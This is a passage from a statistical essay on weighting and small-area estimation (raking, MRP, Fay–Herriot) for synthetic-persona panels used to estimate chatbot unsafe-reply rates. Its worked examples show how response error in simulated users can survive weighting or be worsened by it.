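A cell with no personas can't be weighted, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. The number of empty cells grows quickly as a tester adds attributes. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to divide a Pew poll of 2,062 people by eight attributes, including education, income, religion and region. There were 12,347 combinations, and those with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

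Raking often still runs when some cells are empty, but the results can be misleading. It only multiplies existing weights, so an empty cell stays at zero and neighboring cells get its share. According to Si and Zhou, this amounts to assuming that the group doesn't exist in the population, and it biases the results for any subgroup that includes it. Raking may also never settle on weights that match the totals. A tester can usually write the missing personas, which a pollster can't do. Otherwise, the tester can merge the empty cell with a similar one or estimate its rate with a model that uses data from related cells.

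A cell with only a few personas can produce very large weights. Survey analysts' standard remedy is to trim them. They set a maximum weight, reduce any larger weight to that maximum, and scale up the other weights to keep the total the same. Trimming reduces chance error but brings back some of the composition error that the weights were meant to remove. Suppose the company caps weights at 2. The weight in cell C falls from 2.85 to 2, and the rest rise by about 40%. The effective sample size rises from 484 to about 602, but under-30s now count for 56% of the average instead of 40%, and the estimated rate moves from 1.40% to 1.56%. The standard error falls only from 0.46 to 0.42 points, so trimming barely reduces the total error once the new bias is included.

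According to Chen and colleagues, trimming helps when the weights have little to do with the outcome, because they then mostly add noise, but it loses useful information when the weights are strongly related to the outcome. Pollsters accept that loss because they often can't find more of the people they are missing. Simulated users are easy to add, so the better response to a weight of 2.85 is usually to run more conversations in that cell.

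Soft calibration does not require every total to match exactly. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) treats weighting as an optimization problem. The analyst can require, for example, between 49% and 51% women and forbid any weight from being more than twice or less than half the average. The method then looks for the most even weights that meet these conditions. Si and Zhou instead treat the totals as uncertain figures in a statistical model, because analysts often know them only approximately. This suits distress particularly well, because there is no reliable count of distressed users, and forcing the panel to contain exactly 7% distressed users would treat a guess as a census figure.

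Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the same idea to combinations of attributes. Their weights match each attribute's total exactly and match pairs, triples and larger combinations as closely as possible, giving priority to the simpler ones. A setting controls how closely the weights match these combinations. One extreme gives ordinary raking, and the other gives full cell weighting if there are no empty cells. The researchers recommend plotting the remaining imbalance against the effective sample size and choosing a point on the curve. For their 2016 election data, they chose the setting that achieved 95% of the possible improvement over raking. *SemaPop* (2026) explores a similar trade-off for synthetic populations by stopping the raking after 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 iterations and comparing the fit to the totals, the realism of the combinations and the effective sample size.

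### Getting the mix right before the test

Since testers create their own users, they could avoid weights by creating personas in the same proportions as the population. In the example, this means 360 personas in cell A, 40 in B, 570 in C and 30 in D. The standard error of the overall rate drops from 0.46 to 0.37 points for the same 1,000 conversations, and anyone can compute the average correctly without knowing about weights.

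But the company then learns little about distressed users. With 40 conversations in cell B and a true unsafe-reply rate of 8%, it would expect about three unsafe replies, and the standard error of that cell's rate would be 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the 300 conversations in the original panel. So if the company wants to know how its chatbot treats distressed young people, or whether an update made things worse for them, it should oversample them and use weights to estimate the population rate.

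Oversampling can also make the estimate of the population rate more precise. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule gives each cell a number of cases proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. In the example, this means about 326, 99, 516 and 59 personas. Cell B gets more than twice its proportional number, but the standard error falls only from 0.37 to 0.35 points, which hardly justifies the effort. Oversampling helps more when failures are concentrated in a rare group. If undistressed users received unsafe replies in 0.1% of conversations rather than 1%, the original panel, with half its personas distressed, would have a standard error of 0.16 points after weighting, compared with 0.23 for a proportional panel.

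A panel with plenty of personas in every cell is also easier to reuse. The company can weight it to match its current users, their conversations, or the users of a new product. A proportional panel matches only one of these populations, and only until the user base changes. Oversampling and then weighting is therefore better for most safety tests. Proportional panels make sense when the only goal is a single average and the cells' failure rates don't differ much.

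Testers who want a proportional panel should check the personas they run. Doudkin's full persona files matched national figures for each attribute to within 0.1 points, but the experiments used only the first 500 rows of each file, where shares were off by up to 5.4 points. Barratt and colleagues offer a better way to pick a subset, which searches for a given number of records that, counted equally, come as close as possible to the target figures. Finding the best subset can be impractically slow, but the approximate version is fast. It would suit a tester with a collection the size of MatrAIx and a budget for a thousand conversations.

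### A million Korean personas against official statistics

In April 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, one million synthetic records of Korean adults, which it describes as aligned with the real population. Song and Hong (2026) checked this claim for sex, age and province in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*. They divided the records into 204 cells (two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces) and compared each cell's share with official figures.

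They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. No group of cells can differ in share between the two sources by more than this distance. In the running example, the persona and user shares differ by 6, 26, 37 and 17 points, so the distance is 43 points, which is also how much the panel overstates the share of distressed users.

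The distance between the Korean personas and South Korea's resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 points. Song and Hong compare this to the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people. People aged 70 and over were the most underrepresented, at 15.2% of the records and 16.3% of the register. People aged 19 to 29 were overrepresented by 0.8 points. A dataset with the right totals for sex, age and province but no relation among them would have been 5.2 points away from the register. A perfect random draw of a million people would have been about 0.5 points away by chance.

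A distance of 1.81 points is a small problem for a safety test. If the personas in each cell behave like the real people in it, the error in the average can't exceed that distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest cell rates. With rates between 1% and 8%, as in the example, the error is at most 0.13 points.

However, the result changed a lot depending on which official statistics were used. When Song and Hong used the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the distance fell to 0.56 points, about what chance alone would produce. With the census of all residents, including foreigners, it was 1.42 points. The register leaves out foreigners and counts Koreans at their registered address even if they live abroad, so the three sources describe somewhat different populations.

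The date of the register mattered as much. Across 19 monthly editions between April 2023 and April 2026, the distance ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points, with the closest match in January 2025. The personas stayed the same, but the population changed, and the April 2026 register was itself 1.60 points away from the January 2025 one. Against the January 2025 register, the shortage of people over 70 almost disappeared. The dataset may just reflect slightly older statistics, so the April 2026 comparison isn't good evidence that NVIDIA's method has trouble with old people. The dataset's documentation doesn't list the tables or dates NVIDIA used.

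Raking and cell weighting both worked well. Raking the records to the April 2026 register's totals cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Cell weighting reduced it to zero, as it always does when every cell contains personas. The smallest cell had 246. The effective sample size was about 998,000 with either method. Cell weighting had problems at finer resolution, because splitting age into single years created 2,754 cells, 25 of which had no personas.

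Song and Hong recommend that providers publish the source, date and population definition behind their personas, and that users repeat the check against current figures for the population they want to describe. A company testing a chatbot in South Korea would probably want to include foreign residents, who also use chatbots.

The close match also covers only sex, age and province. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) examined other combinations in the same dataset. According to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently. Under Bae's main coding of occupations, women were 29% of the machine operators and drivers among the personas, compared with 10% in official employment statistics. Only about 1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 were on active military duty, though the real figure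 is over a quarter for men aged 19 to 22 because of conscription. Raking to separate totals for sex and occupation wouldn't fix the surplus of female machine operators, because it would preserve the personas' weak link between sex and occupation.

Even if the personas matched the population exactly on every attribute, any errors in their responses would remain. Song and Hong call demographic alignment necessary but not sufficient for valid responses, though they did not test any responses. They cite a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error, because those attributes explained too little of how people voted.

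## Estimating rates for small groups with multilevel models

A company would want to describe its users by more than age and distress, but each added attribute leaves more cells empty or nearly empty. Adding 20 countries, five reasons for opening the chatbot and three levels of experience with AI turns the example's four cells into 1,200. The company's 1,000 conversations would leave some of these cells empty, and many others would contain only one conversation, so their observed unsafe-reply rate would be either 0% or 100%.

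Running more conversations is of limited help because unsafe replies are rare. Even with 40 conversations in every cell, or 48,000 in total, a cell with a true rate of 1% would show no unsafe replies about two times in three. Pollsters have the same problem when they estimate opinion by state. A national poll of 1,500 Americans can expect more than 100 respondents from only two states, California and Texas, and fewer than 20 from each of 25 others.

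Survey statisticians get around this by using data from other groups to help estimate each group's rate. If distressed users get worse replies in 19 countries, they probably do in the twentieth too, even if the test included hardly any distressed users from that country.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

The best-known method of this kind is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). It estimates each cell's rate with a statistical model fitted to all the data, then averages those rates, weighting each cell by its share of the population. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, introduced the approach and applied it to US pre-election polls, using many more cells than classical weighting could handle. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, used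 polls from 1988 and 1992 to test its estimates against state election results.

For the company's chatbot, using only age, distress and country, the model could be

log-odds of an unsafe reply = baseline + age effect + distress effect + country effect.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are about −4.6 for a rate of 1% and about −2.9 for a rate of 5%. Adding effects on this scale keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%.

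The model is multilevel because it also describes how the effects themselves vary. It treats the 20 country effects as draws from a normal distribution:

country effect ~ Normal(*g* × *z*, *s*²).

Here *z* is something known about each country, such as the chatbot's score on a general test in the country's main language. The model estimates from the data how strongly *z* matters (*g*) and how much countries differ for other reasons (*s*).

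This compromise is called partial pooling. Suppose one country has five conversations, one of them unsafe. Analyzing each country separately would give it a rate of 20% based on almost no evidence, while ignoring countries would give it the same rate as everywhere else. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between, close to what the country's *z* and mix of users predict, because five conversations are too little evidence for a large departure from that prediction. A country with 500 conversations keeps an estimate near its own data. If countries differ little, *s* is small and the model pulls all of them more strongly toward the prediction.

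The fitted model then predicts a rate for every cell, including those with no conversations. The last step is ordinary poststratification, using the predicted rates instead of observed ones. Averaging only the cells in one country gives that country's rate.

The predictions for empty cells depend on the form of the model. In the original four-cell example, suppose the company had run no personas in cell B, distressed users under 30. Undistressed users have a 1% rate in both age groups, so a model that adds the effects of age and distress would give cell B the same 5% rate as older distressed users. The true rate is 8%. Ignoring any pooling, the overall estimate would be 1.28% instead of 1.40%. The error is small in the overall average but large for young distressed users. The model could include an extra effect for being both young and distressed, but the company couldn't estimate the size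 of that effect without conversations in cell B.

MRP also takes more work than weighting. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* notes that MRP needs a separate model for every outcome. One set of raking weights would work for all 39 of SIM-VAIL's scales, while MRP would need 39 models. Pew also notes that in an earlier comparison of other adjustment methods, the choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method.

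### When MRP fails

Early tests of MRP on ordinary national polls were encouraging, but they covered only a handful of questions. In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) tested it on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 people in a large US survey. They treated those people as the whole population, so they knew the "true" opinion in each state. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, ran MRP on each sample and compared the state estimates with the true values.

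The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best. The median was 0.56, and 35% of all samples produced a correlation below 0.50. MRP did well on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for everything else. Earlier tests had relied most on these cultural questions.

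The difference depended mostly on how well the state-level predictors (past presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives) tracked opinion on the question, and on how much states truly differed. With 20 respondents in a state, partial pooling gives little weight to whatever is peculiar to that state, so estimates for two states differ mainly because their predictors or their populations differ. If the predictors are poor, the estimates barely distinguish the states. How well age, education, sex and race predicted individual opinion mattered surprisingly little.

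Jeff Lax and Justin Phillips reasonably argue in *Mister P* (2013) that the test's "true" values for small states were noisy raw averages, which made MRP look worse than it was. They estimate that the real correlations were about a third higher than the test reported. In the same post, Yair Ghitza reanalyzed the data, using MRP on the full surveys as the truth and census figures for the population, and got correlations about 40% higher. Lax and Phillips expect a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points per state when the analyst follows their advice. That advice begins with finding a good state-level predictor, so the two sides agree on the main practical lesson.

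Someone with a single sample and no true values can't easily tell whether the MRP estimates are good. Buttice and Highton (2013) repeated this point in their response, and the disagreement doesn't resolve it. A company that used MRP to rank 20 countries by unsafe-reply rate could get a plausible-looking ranking that mostly reflected its choice of *z*. Comparing users by distress or by what they want from the chatbot would be more reliable, because SIM-VAIL found large differences on both and a tester can run many personas at each level.

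Lax and Phillips also say that effects for combinations of attributes are unnecessary when the goal is to estimate a state total from a small sample. Ghitza adds that these effects can matter much more for subgroups within states. Safety testers usually care about subgroups, so leaving the effects out is riskier for them, as cell B shows.

### Checking what an MRP estimate balances

With raking, an analyst can look at the weights, see which cases dominate the average, and check whether the weighted sample matches the population on attributes that the raking ignored. MRP produces an estimate but no weights. Statisticians can work out equivalent weights when the model is a simple linear regression, but for the logistic models that most people use, no fixed set of weights reproduces the estimate.

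In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) define a substitute weight for each case as the amount the final estimate would move if that case's outcome changed slightly. With ordinary cell weighting, this definition gives the usual weights, such as 2.85 for a conversation in cell C. In a logistic model, the effect of a change depends on all the other outcomes, so the weights are exact only for tiny changes around the observed data. The researchers show that software can calculate the weights from the output of an already fitted model, without refitting it.

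The company can use the weights to test balance. Suppose it added 0.01 to the recorded outcome of every conversation with a distressed user under 30. These users are 4% of the population, so a well-balanced estimate should rise by 4% of 0.01, or 0.0004. If it rises by only 0.00028, the model in effect gives the group a weight of 2.8%, as raking did in the example. The weights also show how much each group contributes to the estimate and how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

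Giordano and colleagues tried this on a survey that used Twitter to recruit 4,364 women married to men and asked whether they had kept their surnames. In the raw data, 46% had. MRP, adjusting for age, education, state and decade of marriage, reduced the estimate to 29%, and raking reduced it to 26%. MRP matched the US population closely on each attribute taken separately but left a substantial imbalance in the combination of education and decade of marriage. Raking balanced that combination even though it wasn't a raking target. But raking also produced some extreme weights, above 30, and its standard error was about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for MRP.

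The true rate is unknown, so the example can't show which estimate was better. It does suggest a specific fix, since the next model could include an effect for education and decade together. An analyst who saw only the 29% would have had no reason to add one. The approximation can become inaccurate for large changes to the data, and Giordano and colleagues recommend checking it.

### The Fay–Herriot model

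MRP needs individual outcomes. An evaluator who has only a rate for each cell and a measure of its precision, or finds it easier to start from those, can instead use a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979. They used it to estimate incomes in small places, and it has become a standard tool of small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that deals with groups too small to measure well on their own.

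The model combines two figures for each cell. The direct estimate uses only the cell's own data. The other is a prediction from a regression fitted across all the cells, using facts about each one, such as the typical age of its users. The weight on the direct estimate is

weight = σ² / (σ² + *d*),

where *d* is the sampling variance of the direct estimate and σ is the between-cell standard deviation, meaning how far true cell rates typically fall from the regression's predictions.

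Take a cell in which reviewers read 40 conversations and found an unsafe reply in 8, a direct estimate of 20%. The regression predicts 10%, and the between-cell standard deviation is 4 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

- The sampling variance is 0.20 × 0.80 / 40 = 0.004, which corresponds to a standard error of 6.3 points.
- The between-cell variance is 0.04² = 0.0016.
- The weight on the direct estimate is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.004) = 0.29.
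- The combined estimate is (0.29 × 20%) + (0.71 × 10%) = 12.9%.

The direct estimate gets less than a third of the weight because chance could easily move it by 6 points, while true rates seldom differ from the prediction by that much. If the reviewers had read 4,000 conversations and still found 20% unsafe, the weight would be 0.98 and the combined estimate 19.8%. A poor regression can therefore badly distort an estimate mainly when the cell has little data.

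If the model is right, combining the figures cuts the standard error from 6.3 to 3.4 points. But that gain is an average over many cells. The model pulls estimates for unusual cells toward typical values, whether those cells are truly unusual or only look so by chance. In a safety test, a cell with a true rate of 20% may be the most important finding. It would be sensible to publish the direct estimate next to the combined one and to review more conversations in any cell where the two are far apart.

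Rare outcomes cause another problem. A cell with no unsafe replies in 40 conversations has an estimated sampling variance of zero, so the formula gives the observed rate of 0% a weight of 1, as if 40 conversations had proved that the chatbot never fails there. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the variance from the predicted rate instead of the observed one. MRP's logistic model doesn't have this problem because it works with individual outcomes, and it is usually the better choice when most cells contain no failures.

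### Small-area estimation applied to AI evaluation

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) tested these methods on two AI datasets in which every outcome was already known. The researchers could therefore sample a tenth of each dataset, estimate each group's average, compare it with the true average, and repeat this 100 times.

The first dataset contained answers from Microsoft's phi-4 model to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. A 10% sample has about 27 questions per type. The researchers first adjusted each type's sample average using an easily obtained prediction for every question, a step closely related to prediction-powered inference (PPI). They then smoothed the adjusted averages with a Fay–Herriot model. The best predictor was each question's difficulty, measured by how many earlier models had answered it correctly.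 The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) as they added each part of the method.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sample average for each question type | 8.2 |
| Adding pooling toward a common average | 8.0 |
| Adding adjustment by question difficulty | 7.2 |
| Adding average difficulty to the regression | 6.1 |
| Adding pooling among types from the same benchmark | 5.9 |

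Pooling alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from useful information about the questions, which agrees with what Buttice and Highton found for US states. With two weaker predictors, each consisting of one earlier model's answers, the full method's error was about 7 points. For every method tested, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

The second dataset, PRISM, is closer to a chatbot test. It holds 68,371 satisfaction ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, that 1,500 people gave to chatbot replies in their own conversations. Kawano and colleagues divided the ratings into 63 groups by chatbot and type of conversation. With a 10% sample, or about 108 ratings per group, the typical error was 2.5 points for plain averages and 1.5 for the best method. In the quarter of groups where plain averages were least precise, the average width of the 95% intervals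 fell from 15 points to 7. Coverage stayed close to 95%.

Part of this gain might not carry over to a real product, because one predictor was whether the participant had chosen the reply over the alternatives. Participants rated chosen replies 82 on average and the others 54, and few companies have such a strong predictor of satisfaction for every reply. With only a judge model's score as the predictor, the error was 1.9 points at best, still a clear improvement. Scoring all 68,371 replies with the judge model cost about six dollars.

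Kawano and colleagues also partly answer the complaint that such estimates cannot be judged from a single sample. Their procedure holds out part of the sample, makes estimates from the rest and compares them with the held-out part. Because the held-out part is small and noisy, every method looks worse than it is, so the procedure subtracts an estimate of that noise. On PRISM, the estimated error for the chosen method was on average 7% above the true error. Without the correction, it was four times too large.

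All of this assumes a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection. To test a violation of this assumption, the researchers drew biased samples from PRISM, in which replies that the participant had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as chosen ones, and analyzed the samples as if they were random. The correlation between a reply's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03, but the estimates of satisfaction were too low. Larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong values, and coverage fell well below 95%. PPI didn't correct the bias either. The judge model scored chosen replies only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the participants' own ratings differed by 28 points.

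Persona panels are not probability samples of users, so a company can't expect to fix the flaws in a thousand simulated conversations by running a million. Using a multilevel model to smooth estimates across cells would make them more stable but would not remove any response error.

### Labeling real people or inventing their answers

Researchers have combined language models with poststratification in two quite different ways, and both can look like "AI polling" from the outside.

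Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, collected Twitter (now X) accounts that had posted about Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. They gave GPT-3.5 the profile and ten posts of each of 4,459 real users and had it predict the user's age, sex, income, education, past vote and current vote. They then used MRP with 117,844 population cells to turn these labels into state estimates.

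Human raters who saw the same accounts agreed with the model's labels more often than expected by chance on everything except education. But the model's income labels were much higher than the raters'. In a sample of 1,000, the model would have put about 590 more people in the top income group than the raters would have.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be on X and posting about the election, even among people with the same demographic attributes, and MRP alone can't correct for this. Cerina and Duch therefore shifted the model's baseline to match each party's national support in conventional polling averages. As a result, the overall level of support came largely from ordinary polls, and the posts supplied information about differences between states and groups.

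The method's estimates of the gap between the two parties were typically off by 6 points per state, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Applying the true national change since 2016 to every state would have given an error of 3 points, though nobody knew that change before the election. The method's 90% intervals contained the true gap in only 65% of states. A larger sample of about 30,000 users, with five posts each, gave false confidence, with an error of 10 points and intervals that contained the true gap in only 14% of states.

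*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system with no human respondents. It creates 5,000 synthetic households whose characteristics match survey data, shows them each month's economic news and has a language model generate their answers to a consumer-confidence survey. Poststratification extends these answers to a much larger synthetic population. A final step adjusts the result for the tendency of public confidence to change slowly.

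Between January 2020 and March 2026, ConsumerSim's estimates of the US confidence index missed by 3.45 points on average. The best conventional forecast, based mainly on the index's own past values, missed by 3.77. The margin was smaller for the European Union (1.61 against 1.68) and almost zero for Japan (1.36 against 1.37). ConsumerSim did best around sudden shocks such as the start of the pandemic, but the language model's knowledge ran to March 2026, so it may have learned from its training data how the public had reacted to those events. Huang and colleagues ran a separate US check on the three months after that date, but this period is too short to show whether it had.

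ConsumerSim is also used to describe which households drive changes in confidence. In its results, for example, gasoline prices affect renters most, and changes in interest rates affect homeowners most. These may be good guesses, but a match with the national index can't confirm them, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

If renters had reacted unexpectedly to an event, some might have posted about it, and Cerina and Duch's method could have detected that despite its bad labels and skewed sample. ConsumerSim's renters would react as the language model predicts. The index might show an error in the total, but only data from real renters could show that renters were the reason.

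## What weighting assumes about how personas behave

Cell weighting, raking and MRP change how much each cell counts, but not how the personas in it behave. The running example has so far assumed that the personas in each cell draw unsafe replies exactly as often as the real people there would. When that assumption is wrong, weighting can leave a large error in place, and sometimes increases it.

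### Splitting the error in two

The total error is the difference between the raw average and the true rate, and the weighted average lies on the way from one to the other:

raw average − true rate = (raw average − weighted average) + (weighted average − true rate).

Both averages in the first bracket use the personas' unsafe-reply rates and differ only in how much each cell counts, so the bracket is the composition error. In the second bracket, both figures count each cell at its share of real users and differ only in the rates, so this is the response error. For each cell, let *p* be its share of the personas, *u* its share of users, *s* the rate among simulated users and *r* the rate among real ones. Adding up over the cells gives

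- composition error = sum of (*p* − *u*) × *s*
- response error = sum of *u* × (*s* − *r*).

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated consumer panels. It calls the two parts "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT".

Suppose the real rates in the company's four cells are 1%, 12%, 2% and 6%.

| Cell | Rate among personas | Rate among real users | Share of users | Contribution to response error, in points |
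|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 30, not distressed | 1% | 1% | 36% | 0 |
| B: under 30, distressed | 8% | 12% | 4% | −0.16 |
| C: 30 or over, not distressed | 1% | 2% | 57% | −0.57 |
| D: 30 or over, distressed | 5% | 6% | 3% | −0.03 |

The true rate is then 2.16%, so the raw average of 3.9% is 1.74 points too high. This error is the sum of a composition error of +2.50 points and a response error of −0.76 points. Weighting removes only the composition error, so the weighted estimate is still 1.40%, which is 0.76 points too low.

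Three-quarters of the remaining error comes from cell C, where the personas are off by only one percentage point. The four-point error in cell B contributes much less because that cell has so few users. An accurate population rate therefore depends heavily on how realistic the ordinary personas are, though testers understandably put most of their effort into the distressed ones.

The size of each part depends on the shares used to calculate it. The basic formula that Tigre and Souto give averages the response error over the panel's mix instead of the users'. In the example, this gives a response error of −1.60 points and a composition error of +3.34, which still add up to +1.74. The response error is twice as large as with user shares because 30% of the panel is in cell B, where the personas are furthest off. A more formal version, which they take from work on prediction models, blends the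 two mixes and would give a response error of −0.85. All of these versions are legitimate, but only the one with user shares gives the error that remains after weighting, so a published response error means little without the shares used to calculate it.

Tigre and Souto also measured the split in real survey data from 2,286 people who rated the two main US parties from 0 to 100 in the 2016 American National Election Studies. An earlier project had used the open model Falcon-40B to simulate a respondent with the same demographic profile as each person. Because the profiles matched, about 97% of the error in the overall averages was response error. Tigre and Souto then used the whole simulated panel to estimate how two groups rate their own party. Reweighting cut the error in the panel's average from 33.1 points to 21.6 for young Democrats, and from 28.8 to 14.5 for older Republicans. Falcon-40B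 dates from 2023, and a current model might well do better.

The mix of personas can also matter a lot. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a language model derive personas from public behavioral data. Personas from sources unrelated to the survey rarely predicted a group's answers better than a basic demographic description did, largely because the people they were based on came from a different population. Assigning the personas accurately to the survey's demographic groups improved the match substantially.

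### When weighting makes the estimate worse

Now suppose the real rates are 3%, 15%, 4% and 10%, which makes the true rate 4.26%. The raw average of 3.9% is close to the true rate, but the weighted average of 1.40% is only about a third of it. The composition error is still +2.50 points, because it depends only on the persona results and the shares, but the response error is now −2.86 points. These errors nearly cancel in the raw average. Weighting removes only the composition error, which leaves the weighted average 2.86 points too low.

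Weighting makes the estimate worse whenever the two errors point in opposite directions and the response error is more than half the size of the composition error. In the example, that happens if the true rate is above 2.65%.

The company can't tell from its test whether the true rate is 2.16% or 4.26%, because the 1,000 conversations and the 39 unsafe ones are the same in both cases.

Evaluators may be able to guess the direction of each error. SIM-VAIL's surplus of severely ill users and its instruction to provoke failures probably both raise its average, so weighting would bring the average closer to the truth but leave it too high. Weighting is more dangerous when a panel has too many distressed personas and they are easier to deal with than real distressed people. The early simulated users in VERA-MH, who wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, may have been like that.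 Weighting such a panel would correct the excess of distressed personas but not their unrealistic good manners, so the chatbot would look safer than it is.

Even so, the raw average is not a better estimate in general, because it still depends on how many personas of each kind the company happened to write. The weighted figure can at least be interpreted as the rate the chatbot would have if real users behaved like the personas.

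### Personas have to be right on average

Unless errors in different cells happen to cancel, the weighted average equals the true rate only if the personas in each cell draw unsafe replies as often as the real people in that cell do. Individual personas don't have to match individual people, because errors within a cell can offset one another.

The direct check is to compare each cell's rate with the rate in a sample of real conversations. This is hardest for the cells that matter most, such as cell C. In 1,000 real conversations from that cell, the company would expect 20 unsafe ones, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. That is only just precise enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from 1%.

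A cheaper check, which needs no real users, is to have several models play the same personas. If the results differ widely, at least some of the models must be wrong. If the results agree, that is much weaker evidence that the models are right. In Tigre and Souto's data, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all produced ratings of the Democratic Party that were highest among Democrats, lower among independents and lowest among Republicans, as they were among real respondents. But simulated Democrats gave the party an average rating of 90 with GPT-3.5 and 55 with Falcon-40B, while real Democrats gave it 73. A tester who only wants to know which group fares worst could use the ranking, but one estimating a rate for the whole population needs accurate levels.

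The most direct report of poststratification failing on simulated answers comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes the work, by Andrew Gordon and colleagues. They surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and had an AI system interview the same people. They then tried to reproduce the answers with a language model, first giving it no information about the respondents, then demographic personas, and finally those personas with the interview transcripts.

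When the model played the 996 people one at a time from demographic personas, the error in the distribution of answers was roughly three times as large as when it estimated the overall distribution directly. The simulated respondents kept giving the stereotypical answer for their group. Adding the transcripts halved the loss of variety, but the results were still no more accurate than the single overall estimate. Asking for the probability of each answer from each persona, instead of one forced choice, helped more and cut the error by 35% to 48%. Gordon says that MRP couldn't reduce the remaining error, and that no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

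Prolific has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to human participants. The budget in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) includes a Prolific fee of $3.33 for each person paid $10. The MRP result is still believable, because the simulated respondents copied the real ones person by person, which left little composition error for MRP to remove. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that MRP is useless for a badly skewed panel.

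### Simulated respondents who are too typical

A much larger study gives a better idea of what makes up the response error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used data on 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each person's persona was written from 31 of their survey answers: their country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values such as how much they care about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each persona and answered 15 other questions from the survey on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

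The researchers measured how much of the variation in answers a regression could predict from the 31 attributes. The figure was 19% for real people, 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini. They call this over-determination, meaning that a persona determines a simulated respondent's answer far more tightly than the same facts determine a real person's. With the survey's own poststratification weights applied, the figures were 18%, 69% and 73%. Weights change how much each respondent counts, so they can't weaken the link between a persona and its answer.

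Over-determination alone wouldn't make a weighted average wrong, because the weighted mean would still be correct if every simulated respondent gave exactly the average answer of the real people with that profile. But Suchecki and Florès found that the averages were also wrong. Across the 15 questions, the mean simulated answer differed from the mean human answer by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. For example, the simulated respondents were more interested in politics than the real ones and less in favor of teaching children obedience. Composition error can't explain these differences, since each persona was based on the real respondent it was compared with.

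The missing variety matters more in a safety test than in most opinion surveys, because unsafe replies may depend on unusual behavior. In the European survey, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but only 0.1% of the simulated answers did. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply only when a user is exceptionally insistent, and that insistence follows a bell curve among users with the same profile, with 2.3% insistent enough to trigger the reply. Gemini's answers had about a third as much unexplained variation as people's. If simulated users had the right average insistence but only a third of the variation, about 0.03% would trigger the unsafe reply, and the test would miss nearly every failure. The comparison with Gemini is somewhat unfair, since part of the unexplained variation among people comes from mood and careless answering, but unsafe replies could depend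 on a user's mood too.

Running the same persona again restores little of the variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people. A ten-turn conversation leaves more room for differences than one survey answer, so simulated users may vary more between runs.

The models also relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. For a question about personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute from the persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

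In a chatbot test, the attribute closest in meaning is often "distressed". A simulated user with that label will probably talk about distress in every conversation, while real people with depression mostly don't. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, people with high depression scores discussed mental health in only 5.7% of their conversations. If the company's distressed personas talk about nothing else, the 8% in cell B may be a fair rate for conversations about distress, but it is probably too high for distressed young people's conversations overall.

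Personas can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Smith (2026) reports this for demographic groups in simulated surveys in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. This exaggeration makes weighting move an estimate too far. If the real rates in the example were 2%, 5%, 2% and 4%, faithful personas would have given a raw average of 3.3% and a weighted average of 2.18%, a shift of 1.12 points. With the exaggerated personas, the shift is 2.50 points.

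### The cells have to capture what drives behavior

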